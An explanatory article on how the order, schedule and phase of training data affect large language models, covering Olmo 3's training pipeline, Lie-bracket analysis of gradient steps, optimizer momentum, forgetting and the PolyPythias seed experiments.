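# How the order and timing of training data shape a model's behavior

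## What does it mean for a model to depend on the order of its training data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers through a long series of small corrections. Each correction uses a small part of the training text and starts from the numbers the previous correction produced, so training on the same texts in a different order can produce a different model. How much the models differ, and in what ways, has to be measured. This is difficult because developers seldom change the order of the data without also changing something else.

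### One training step

The smaller version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to study because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published its data, code and intermediate versions along with the final model (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training example is a stretch of tokens, 8,192 of them in this case. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did. For an example of $T$ tokens it is

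$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero.

The training program averages this loss over a batch, here 512 examples or about 4.2 million tokens. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter which together point in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

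$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, g_k(\theta_k).$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient on batch $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Optimizers used in practice also keep running averages of past gradients, which complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the idea.) Order can matter because the program computes the gradient at $\theta_k$, the parameters the model has reached after training on the earlier batches.

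The learning rate follows a schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then declines to a tenth of that. The run covers 5.93 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.4 million steps of 4.2 million tokens each. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the shuffle of the data. Even the same seed does not guarantee an identical model. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) lists small hardware irregularities among the sources of randomness in training.

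### From pretraining to post-training

Developers train a model in several phases, using more than one dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through six phases, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

| Phase | Material | Objective | Learning rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | Predict the next token | Peak 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.93 trillion tokens |
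| Midtraining | Selected web pages and PDFs, math, code, questions and answers, instructions, reasoning traces | Predict the next token | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long PDFs plus midtraining data | Predict the next token, in sequences eight times as long | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with model answers | Predict the next token, on part of the text only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 45.4 billion tokens |
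| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Make the better answer likelier relative to the worse | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, falling | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | Earn reward for the model's own answers | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, constant | 104,869 prompts |

The first three phases produce the base model, and everything after that is post-training. Many reports call midtraining "annealing", after the slow cooling of metal, because the learning rate usually decays toward zero during this phase. The term "midtraining" is new, and Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that it has no standard definition. They use it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialized data with general text and is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. They describe a training run as a sequence of pairs,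 each consisting of a dataset and an objective. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents the run as nested functions, $M_{\mathrm{post}}[M_{\mathrm{mid}}[M_{\mathrm{pre}}[M_{\mathrm{rand}}]]]$, in which each phase takes the model produced by the previous one, starting from random parameters.

Developers also run the training phases in different orders. According to Ettinger and colleagues, developers extended the context window of Llama 3.1 before midtraining, of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after midtraining, and of GLM 4.5 after supervised fine-tuning.

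### The claim that only the dataset matters

In June 2023 James Betker, who had been training generative models at OpenAI for almost a year, published a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. He argued that models with enough parameters, trained for long enough on the same dataset, converge to the same point, and that the architecture, optimizer and other settings of a run affect only how efficiently they get there. A model's behavior, he wrote, is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset rather than to the model's parameters.

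Betker's evidence comes from comparing image generators. He noticed that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in stages, produced the same images whether they were built from convolutional layers or transformers. Generators that produce a picture piece by piece also gave the same images. He includes no measurements or pictures, so readers cannot tell how similar the images were.

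*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports this kind of convergence among image generators trained on a single dataset. It compares seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and finds that any two of them turn the same noise into similar images. The result held across architectures and training procedures, including one case in which a model had learned from another model rather than from scratch.

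Betker's phrase "the same point" is wrong if it refers to parameters. Kwok and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it, made a small change to the copy's parameters, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. When the researchers mixed the finished networks' parameters in varying proportions, the mixtures had higher loss than either network, a sign that the two had settled in separate low-loss regions. The effect shrank quickly as the change was made later in training. But the two networks performed about equally well, and Betker was talking about behavior. His claim is consistent with this experiment if behavior means overall performance, though it may or may not hold under a finer measure.

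Betker leaves open nearly every question about timing. His post includes no comparison in which the order of the data changed, and it doesn't mention schedules or phases. His claim also depends heavily on the condition "long enough". Olmo 3's pretraining makes one pass over its data mix, so an example that comes at a bad time isn't repeated unless the mix contains duplicates. The products he names at the end of the post are chat systems, which their makers train in several phases. In reinforcement learning, it isn't even obvious what "the dataset" would be, since the model trains on answers it wrote itself, and those answers depend on its earlier training.

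The claim is testable only if "dataset" means the collection of examples, including repetitions, without regard to their order. If order counted as part of the dataset, no experiment on order could disprove the claim.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer's training data includes a textbook chapter on balancing chemical equations. If she drops the chapter, or shows it three times instead of once, she changes the dataset. If she keeps every example but moves the chapter from the first week of pretraining to the last, she changes only the data order. If she raises the share of all science text from 5 percent early in the run to 20 percent late, she changes the data schedule, and also the total amount of science text unless she compensates elsewhere. If she moves the chapter from pretraining to fine-tuning, she changes the phase in which the model sees it.

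The effects of example difficulty and of a changing data mixture can be hard to separate in experiments. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports training runs on Pythia, a family of small open models, with the data either shuffled or sorted by one of three linguistic scores. The corpus came from many sources with different typical scores, so sorting the examples also sorted the sources. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot separate the two effects.

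A change of phase alters much more than the order of the data, most obviously the learning rate. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers commonly introduce high-quality data just when the learning rate is dropping fastest, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes phases that change data quality, optimization schedule and context length together. In Olmo 3, midtraining begins at about seven times the learning rate at which pretraining ended. The batches also shrink, from 4.2 million tokens in pretraining to 2.1 million in midtraining and about 1 million in fine-tuning, so a single page makes up a larger part of the training step in which it appears.

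The format of the data can also change with the training phase. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use instruction data from an earlier project, Tülu 3, during midtraining instead of saving it for fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, such data normally carries special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. With those markers left in, the midtrained model scored 0 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Without them it scored 49.43, and a version that kept the chat layout but spelled out the markers in ordinary text scored 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had started to emit the markers in its answers, which mostly just interfered with the program that extracts the result. The team replaced the markers with blank lines. The instruction data therefore differed in format between the two phases, and anyone who had kept it identical would have concluded that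 using instruction data early does serious harm.

The training objective also changes between stages. In pretraining, a chemistry chapter contributes a loss on every token. If it is rewritten as a prompt and an answer for fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the answer, and preference tuning also requires a worse answer for comparison. The number of repetitions changes too. Olmo 3's fine-tuning makes two passes over its data, and two thirds of its long-context phase is text from the midtraining mix.

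Even careful work has trouble isolating the effect of order. Liu and colleagues compared midtraining with an abrupt switch to specialized data, using small models trained on 128 billion tokens. The midtraining group saw 20 percent code from 12.6 billion tokens onward, while the other group saw only code from 83 billion tokens onward. The midtraining group did better on code and retained general text better. But the groups differed in when the code started, what share of the data it made up, and whether any general text remained. They also differed in how much code they saw, which by simple arithmetic was about 23 billion tokens for the midtraining group and 45 billion for the other. The result is therefore useful for choosing between these two recipes but is weak evidence about the effect of order itself.

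A clean test would rearrange the examples while holding the dataset, initial parameters, format, objective and learning rate schedule fixed. But if the learning rate declines during training, an example moved later is also trained on at a lower rate, up to ten times lower within Olmo 3's pretraining. To remove this effect too, the experimenter has to keep the learning rate constant.

### Path dependence, by chance and by design

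Path dependence is how much a model's final behavior depends on the course of its training, apart from the contents of the dataset. Data order and the learning rate schedule are two sources of it. Alignment researchers disagree about how path dependent training is, partly because the answer affects whether the results of a safety check halfway through training still hold at the end.

Order dependence can refer to how much a model's results vary across ordinary training runs, such as ten runs with ten different seeds. It can also refer to how much someone could change the results by deliberately choosing the order. Evidence about one kind of dependence is poor evidence about the other.

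Ordinary variation in data order often appears to have modest effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of text contribute most and least to Pythia models at each stage, and finds the broad pattern stable across seeds, except in one run of the 410-million-parameter model where training went wrong. But comparing seeds can't show that order hardly matters, because random shuffles all mix the data thoroughly. If 500 pages of prose and 500 pages of code are shuffled at random, the chance that all the code lands after all the prose is less than one in 10²⁹⁹. Even a thousand seeds therefore wouldn't show what happens when the code comes last, which a developer can easily arrange.

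The preprint *The Order Is The Message* (2026) makes the most extreme claim of this kind. It reports that a model learned information present only in the order of its examples and not in any individual example. If the result holds up, comparing random shuffles would not have revealed this effect. A model can thus show very little path dependence across random orders but a good deal when the order is chosen deliberately. Betker's observation applies, at best, only to random orders.

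### Where a difference can show

Whether two models count as "the same" also depends on what one looks at. Loss is the usual yardstick and a forgiving one, since it is an average, and two models can reach the same average while disagreeing about particular sentences. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses a stricter measure. For a given context $s$, it takes two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that differ in their seeds and compares their whole distributions over the next token:

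$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more, so a higher conv means closer agreement. Earlier work looked at correlations between models' predictions instead. These can be misleading, because the predictions of two simple models may correlate almost perfectly even when one model is much more confident and gives quite different probabilities.

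Benchmark scores are coarser but closer to what users care about. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice with different seeds for the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, then averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. The merged model beat one run by 2.9 points on a group of math tests and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. On one test in that group, GSM Symbolic, they differed by about 3 points. Both runs started from a pretrained model, so the seed affected little besides the order of the data.

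There is less reason to expect two models to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes them toward the same predictions on text like the training text, but on a kind of prompt that neither was trained on, only the general tendencies they happened to learn push them toward agreement.

Finally, two models may respond differently to further training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 1-billion-parameter models on the same Python code. One model in each pair had been pretrained only on web text, and the other on web text with 20 percent code mixed in from early on. After fine-tuning, their losses on web text were almost identical (3.075 and 3.070), but the model that had already seen code had a lower loss on Python (1.888, compared with 2.174). The two models were pretrained on different datasets, so this doesn't test the effect of order, but it shows that a large difference between models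 can appear on one measure and not on another. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* similarly claims that leaving out learning rate decay at the end of pretraining improves the results of later fine-tuning.

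## Why does the order of gradient updates change the result?

Some methods of learning from data give the same answer in any order. The standard example is Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for each hypothesis $h$, the prior, and multiplies it by the probability that $h$ gave to each observation:

$$p(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto p(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid h).$$

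A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80 percent of the time. One head and one tail multiply the probability of "fair" by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the probability of "weighted" by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whichever came first. Order is irrelevant only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the learner gives a sequence of observations the same probability as any rearrangement of it. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) starts from this property and examines when neural networks come close to it.

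Even methods in the Bayesian family can depend on the order of the data. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) points out that Jeffrey's rule, a way of updating on uncertain evidence, generally gives different results in different orders. Approximation can also make the order matter. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (2024) trains neural networks to draw samples from the updated probabilities, one dataset after another. The result after two updates depended on which dataset came first when the first network was poorly trained, but this dependence almost disappeared when both networks were accurate.

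Ordinary training is further from the ideal because it keeps one set of parameters instead of a probability for every hypothesis, and those parameters don't record how much evidence produced them. *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025) notes that a method that keeps only one best estimate needs careful design and a sophisticated learning rate schedule to do as well as one trained on all the data at once.

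### The difference between two steps

Take two batches, A and B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the starting parameters $\theta_0$. A step on A moves the parameters to $\theta_0 - \eta g_A$, and the training program then computes B's gradient at this new point. For a small step, that gradient is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The two orders therefore end at

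$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A+g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3),$$
$$\theta_{BA} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A+g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B + O(\eta^3),$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. The largest part of the movement, $-\eta(g_A+g_B)$, is the same in both. Subtracting leaves

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

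Each batch changes the gradient that the next one produces, and the two changes generally don't match.

A model with a single parameter, $\theta$, illustrates this. Let A's loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and B's loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, lowest at −1. Training starts at $\theta=0$ with a constant learning rate of 0.1.

| Updates | Order | Final parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | A, then B | −0.01 |
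| 1 of each | B, then A | +0.01 |
| 100 of each | All A, then all B | −0.99995 |
| 100 of each | All B, then all A | +0.99995 |
| 100 of each | A, B, A, B, … | −0.053 |
| 100 of each | B, A, B, A, … | +0.053 |

In the first row, the step on A moves the parameter to 0.1. B's gradient there is 1.1, compared with 1.0 at 0, so the second step overshoots to −0.01. The formula gives the gap between the first two rows exactly. Both Hessians equal 1, $g_A$ is −1 and $g_B$ is 1, so the difference is 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02. The last four rows use the same dataset, starting point and learning rate, but the final parameter ranges from almost −1 to almost +1.

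### The Lie bracket

The expression $H_B g_A - H_A g_B$ is a Lie bracket, a tool from differential geometry. Each loss assigns an arrow to every point in parameter space, showing the direction in which training on that loss would move the parameters. The Lie bracket of two such fields of arrows measures the gap between the endpoints reached by following them in opposite orders. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived this bracket as a correction term for two successive steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain training rule without running averages.

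If the bracket is zero everywhere, the two kinds of training commute. For very small steps, *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) finds that the outcome then depends only on how much data comes from each source, not on the data schedule. James Betker's claim about datasets could be true in this way, at least for a given starting point. But the condition is hard to meet. For two bowl-shaped quadratic losses, the bowls must have the same lowest point, and their Hessians must commute, meaning that they give the same product in either order. This happens when the axes of the bowls line up. In the one-parameter example, the Hessians commute but the lowest points differ, so order matters.

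Two batches drawn from the same mixture of text come closer to meeting the condition than a batch of prose and a batch of code. Dherin argues that gradients from the same mixture are more likely to be aligned, which makes a small bracket more likely. A sharp change in the data makes a large bracket more likely. Random shuffling also cancels some of the effect of order, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of the bracket and each order is equally likely.

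*Commutator Memory* (2026) proves that when the steps are small enough, one can tell from the final parameters, to leading order, which of two updates came first. It also shows that subtracting $\eta^2$ times the bracket from the A-then-B result recovers the B-then-A result, up to terms of order $\eta^3$. In the example, this correction gives −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01. The calculation needs the gradients and Hessians of both batches, so it is far from reconstructing the data order of a finished language model.

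### From two steps to a training run

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the formula on small networks, including a convolutional network with about 140,000 parameters that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. After one step on each of two tasks at a learning rate of 0.01, the measured gap between the two orders was 0.996 times the predicted length and pointed in almost exactly the predicted direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, the length still matched the prediction, but the direction had begun to deviate from it.

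The results over hundreds of steps were mixed. Kwapong measured the bracket early in training on the second task and compared it with how much the order eventually changed the loss on the first task. On three setups where the network had learned the first task well, the rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On the convolutional network that had confirmed the formula for one step, they were 0.03 and 0.29, which gives almost no support for using the formula over a whole run. That network had reached only 78 percent accuracy on two-class tasks, so it still had a large gradient on the first task when training moved to the second. Movement along this gradient changed the loss in a way the bracket doesn't measure.

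For language models, Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the bracket to predict which of two orders gives the lower loss on some third kind of text, E. To leading order,

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

If this is negative, A should come first. Sweeney tested this prediction by training part of the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on pairs of text sources such as legal documents and source code. With one plain gradient step per source, the prediction was right in 93 percent of 1,020 trials. Its accuracy fell to 81.5 percent with 20 steps per source and 65.3 percent with 50 steps. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Pretraining has over a million steps. The bracket explains why order matters locally, but nobody can add up the brackets at the start of a run to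 predict where it will end.

Rukhovich and colleagues tested longer stretches of training, using a small GPT-2 model trained on English and Russian. They began with equal shares of the two languages, then trained for 4,000 steps with more of one and 4,000 with more of the other. They compared the result with a model that had seen the same total amount of each language, in equal shares throughout. The schedule changed the losses, which were about 3, by only 0.004 to 0.035, or at most about 1 percent. The bracket predicted the direction of the changes at three of four starting points, but estimated their size poorly.

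### The optimizer has a memory too

The derivation so far assumes that the next update depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. Most training doesn't work like that. With momentum, the optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves the parameters along it:

$$m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + g_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, m_{k+1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the results in the first two rows of the example change. The step on A again moves the parameter to 0.1. But at the second step the optimizer applies 0.9 of A's gradient along with all of B's, so the two nearly cancel and the parameter ends at +0.08. Training on B and then A ends at −0.08. The gap is eight times as large as before and has the opposite sign, because the first batch's gradient is applied in two steps and the second's in only one. Much of this gap is temporary, since the optimizer would go on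 applying the second batch's gradient in further steps, but it remains if the run stops here.

The main part of the gap is $\eta\beta(g_B - g_A)$, which shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) derives this scaling for optimizers that carry state from step to step. At the small learning rates used in fine-tuning, the shuffle could therefore matter much more than it would if the gap came from the bracket alone.

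Majromax and pb1729 discussed a practical case of the same problem online. pb1729 had computed brackets between individual training examples for a convolutional network trained with Adam, an optimizer that uses momentum and rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Majromax objected that Adam's updates don't follow the plain gradient. pb1729 agreed, and worked out that momentum adds a term that isn't a Lie bracket. pb1729 thinks the brackets may still be informative, but they no longer describe the whole effect of swapping two examples.

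In Sweeney's experiments with AdamW, the variant of Adam common in language model training, the bracket predicted the better order in only 57.1 percent of trials at 20 steps per source, compared with 81.5 percent with plain steps. Sweeney suggests that the right calculation would treat the parameters and both of Adam's running averages as one state, but leaves the theory for later work.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the half-life of a past gradient in these averages as $\log 0.5/\log\beta$ steps, which is about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and about 690 for $\beta = 0.999$. Weight decay in AdamW makes past updates fade from the parameters themselves, usually much more slowly. The survey also covers other kinds of state, such as the running statistics that some networks use to normalize their inputs. Developers can reset the averages and these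 other kinds of state between training phases or carry them over, so two developers could use the same data in the same order, start each phase from the same parameters, and still get different models.

### When later training erases the difference

Good mixing and small steps together remove most of the effect of order. In the example, strict alternation of A and B settles at $-\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is −0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and −0.005 at 0.01. As the learning rate shrinks, this value approaches 0, where the average of the two losses is lowest. Small steps don't help when the data come in blocks. At a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand updates on A followed by a thousand on B still end very near −1.

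A decaying learning rate can remove the effect of order in this example. If the rate at step $k$ is $1/k$, the parameter after each step is exactly the average of the targets so far. A hundred updates on A take it to 1, and a hundred on B then bring it back to 0. Every other order of the same updates also ends at 0, because the smaller steps of later updates exactly offset the extra influence they would have from coming last. This schedule works because both losses have the same constant curvature. In a neural network, curvature varies between batches and between regions of parameter space, so no such simple schedule makes order irrelevant.

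Convexity is the condition people cite most often. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. *The Order Is The Message* states that under convexity the order of updates is irrelevant to the final solution. That is true only of runs that reach the minimum of the combined loss. Both losses in the example are convex, and one pass through the data in blocks still ended near −1 or +1. Convexity does bring separated runs in the example back together if they then train on the same batches in the same order. Over a hundred such batches, a gap of 0.02 shrinks by a tenth at every step and ends below a millionth.

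Repetition can make up for bad ordering if the tasks are compatible. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models with more parameters than any single task needs. They assumed that at least one setting of the parameters, $w^*$, solves every task perfectly, and they trained on each task until its loss was zero before moving to the next. In this setting, training on a task moves the parameters to the nearest point that solves it. Geometrically, this is a projection $P$:

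$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*).$$

A projection never increases the distance to $w^*$. With two tasks and two parameters, the solutions of each task form a line, and the lines cross at $w^*$. Alternating between the tasks moves the parameters from one line to the other, closer to the crossing each time.

Evron and colleagues measured forgetting as the average loss on all the tasks seen so far. If $T$ tasks in $d$ dimensions repeat in a fixed cycle, then after training on $k$ tasks, counting repeats, forgetting is at most $T^2$ times the smaller of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $d/k$. If each task is picked at random, the expected forgetting is at most $d/k$, however many tasks there are. Both bounds go to zero as $k$ grows, but for arbitrary sequences with no repetition, they constructed cases where forgetting is as bad as it can be. Compatible tasks therefore don't guarantee low forgetting unless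 the tasks repeat.

Forgetting also depends on how similar the tasks are. After one pass through two tasks, it is worst when the lines cross at an intermediate angle. Moving to the second line hardly disturbs the first task if the lines are nearly parallel, and leads straight to the crossing if they are perpendicular. After many repetitions, forgetting is worst for nearly parallel lines, because each projection brings the parameters only a little closer to the crossing.

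Evron and colleagues also show that the parameters can approach $w^*$ arbitrarily slowly even while forgetting falls at the guaranteed rate. A model could then do well on everything it has trained on while its parameters, and perhaps its answers to unfamiliar inputs, still reflect the order of the tasks. Projections also never change the parameters along directions in which no task has any data, so the parameters keep their initial values along those directions.

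Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, found something similar for linear classifiers trained for a fixed number of steps per task. If one boundary can separate the classes in every task, and the tasks repeat cyclically or at random, the classifier's direction converges to the boundary with the widest margin for all tasks together. Training on a single task would favor that task's own widest-margin boundary, which may be very different. If no single boundary works for every task, cyclic training still converges to the unique minimum of the combined loss.

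### Why neural networks lack this guarantee

The loss of a neural network isn't convex. It has many low regions, and a small difference in position can decide which one training reaches. Suppose two runs start with steps A and B from the example, but in opposite orders, so that the parameter is at −0.01 in one run and +0.01 in the other. Let all later batches in both runs have the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, each run is close to the bottom of its own valley within a hundred steps, and the gap between them has grown from 0.02 to nearly 2. More of the same data wouldn't bring them back together.

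Real networks can behave this way early in training, as in the experiment where Kwok and colleagues changed a single parameter. Behavior may change little, because some low regions differ only in which unit does which job. The mathematics does not guarantee that different orders lead to different behavior, or that later training will remove the differences.

### What experiments on initialization show

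One way to test how much of its past a network retains is to change its starting point and see whether the trained network differs. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* with residual networks, a common kind of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random initial parameters by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how much average test accuracy varied across these factors.

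With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points, from about 85 percent at the smallest starting scale to under 59 percent at the largest, though every network classified more than 99.5 percent of its training images correctly. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, Adam reduced it to 4.3 points and AdamW to 4.7. Das and colleagues also reduced the spread with SGD, to 0.3 points, by raising the learning rate to 0.01 and adding a strong penalty on large parameters. A standard, well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images reduced it to 0.0 and gave the highest accuracy in the study.

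Das and colleagues explain this with a model that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts with their product. If training takes infinitely small steps, the quantity $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, however long training lasts, so the model keeps a permanent record of its starting point. Weight decay shrinks this quantity exponentially. The noise of finite steps on random batches also wears it away, though more slowly, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam break the symmetry that protects it. From this they estimate how much erasing each mechanism has done after $K$ steps:

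$$\text{noise: } \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k<K}\eta_k^2, \qquad \text{weight decay: } \lambda\sum_{k<K}\eta_k, \qquad \text{adaptive steps: } \sum_{k<K}\eta_k,$$

where $b$ is now the batch size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The numbers fit reasonably well. In the low-rate SGD runs the noise sum was only about 0.012 even after 5,000 passes, which explains why patience didn't help. With weight decay, a sum of 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points, while a sum of 4.7 brought it below 1. Das and colleagues present these sums as a way to organize their experiments, since they derived them from much simpler models than the networks they trained.

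Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial parameters but never compared different data orders, so their experiments don't show that modern optimizers make history, including data order, irrelevant. They also averaged over ten seeds at each scale before computing the spread, so two runs with different shuffles could disagree on many images even if the spread was zero. Their networks saw the same small set of images hundreds of times, whereas a language model may see most of its text once.

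The result of training can depend strongly on the order of updates even when it barely depends on the starting point. In the one-parameter example, a hundred updates on A followed by a hundred on B reduce the starting point's influence by a factor of more than a billion. The parameter ends near −1 wherever it started, but it would end near +1 if the updates on B came first.

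## How much do models differ when only the random shuffle changes?

Few pretraining runs repeat the same text in a new shuffle, because each one costs as much as the original. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public sets of repeated runs. It adds nine runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this makes 50 runs, each lasting 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens.

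In these 50 runs, the seed changes both the initial parameters and the shuffle, so nobody can attribute a difference between two runs to order alone. The suite also includes 160-million-parameter models intended to separate the two effects. Three "data-seed" models start from the original's initial parameters and see the text in a new order. Three "weight-seed" models were meant to start from new initial parameters and see the text in the original order, but they have a defect that other researchers discovered more than a year later.

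Even the data-seed models differ in slightly more than order. The training software shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of equal length. A new shuffle places each document next to different ones, so the exact sequences of one run don't reappear in another.

### Similar scores, different answers

van der Wal and colleagues scored the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, every model did no better than guessing. On the other four, which include simple science questions, models of the same size scored much alike whatever their seed, with two exceptions among the 50 runs.

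The models agreed less on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. From about step 10,000 until the end of training, it stayed near 0.5 for models that differed only in their seed. If a test has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models pick the same option 62.5 percent of the time. They can have the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. Some of this is probably guesswork, since models this small don't know many of the answers.

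Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, which uses five seeds at each size, finds a similar rise and fall in agreement between the models' full next-token probabilities. Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each word is and barely use context, so their predictions become very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context in different ways, and agreement drops sharply even though every model's loss keeps falling. Agreement then recovers slowly, though faster in larger models. The smallest models end training with about as much agreement as they had before it began.

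How much models with different seeds agree depends heavily on the word. They largely agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they differ more at the end of training than at the start, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every word. These measurements use only 4,662 tokens of test text. The measurements at 410 million parameters also include seed 3, one of the two exceptional runs, so they may understate how much normal models of that size agree.

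### Two runs that went wrong

Both exceptions were runs with 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss spiked, and their benchmark scores dropped suddenly and stayed below those of the other eight runs. To see how the runs differed, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and variance, for every saved version of each model. They then fitted a statistical model that sorts the versions into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two failing runs entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to earlier states.

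The normal runs at 160 million parameters moved from the second state to the third at around step 18,000, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps. The timing varied much more at 410 million parameters, even excluding the two failed runs.

The failing runs left the normal path long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final scores reliably, which limits the method's use as an early warning. They also can't tell whether the shuffle or the initial parameters caused the failures, since both changed. With only two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

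### A comparison that lost its control group

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026) used the separate data-seed and weight-seed models to compare the effects of data order and initialization. It scores each training example by how far its update moves the parameters toward their final values. By this measure, literature contributes relatively more early in training, and science and technology contribute more later. This pattern was stable across ordinary seeds. It hardly varied among the weight-seed models and varied somewhat more among the data-seed models, which the paper suggests may mean that order matters more than initialization.

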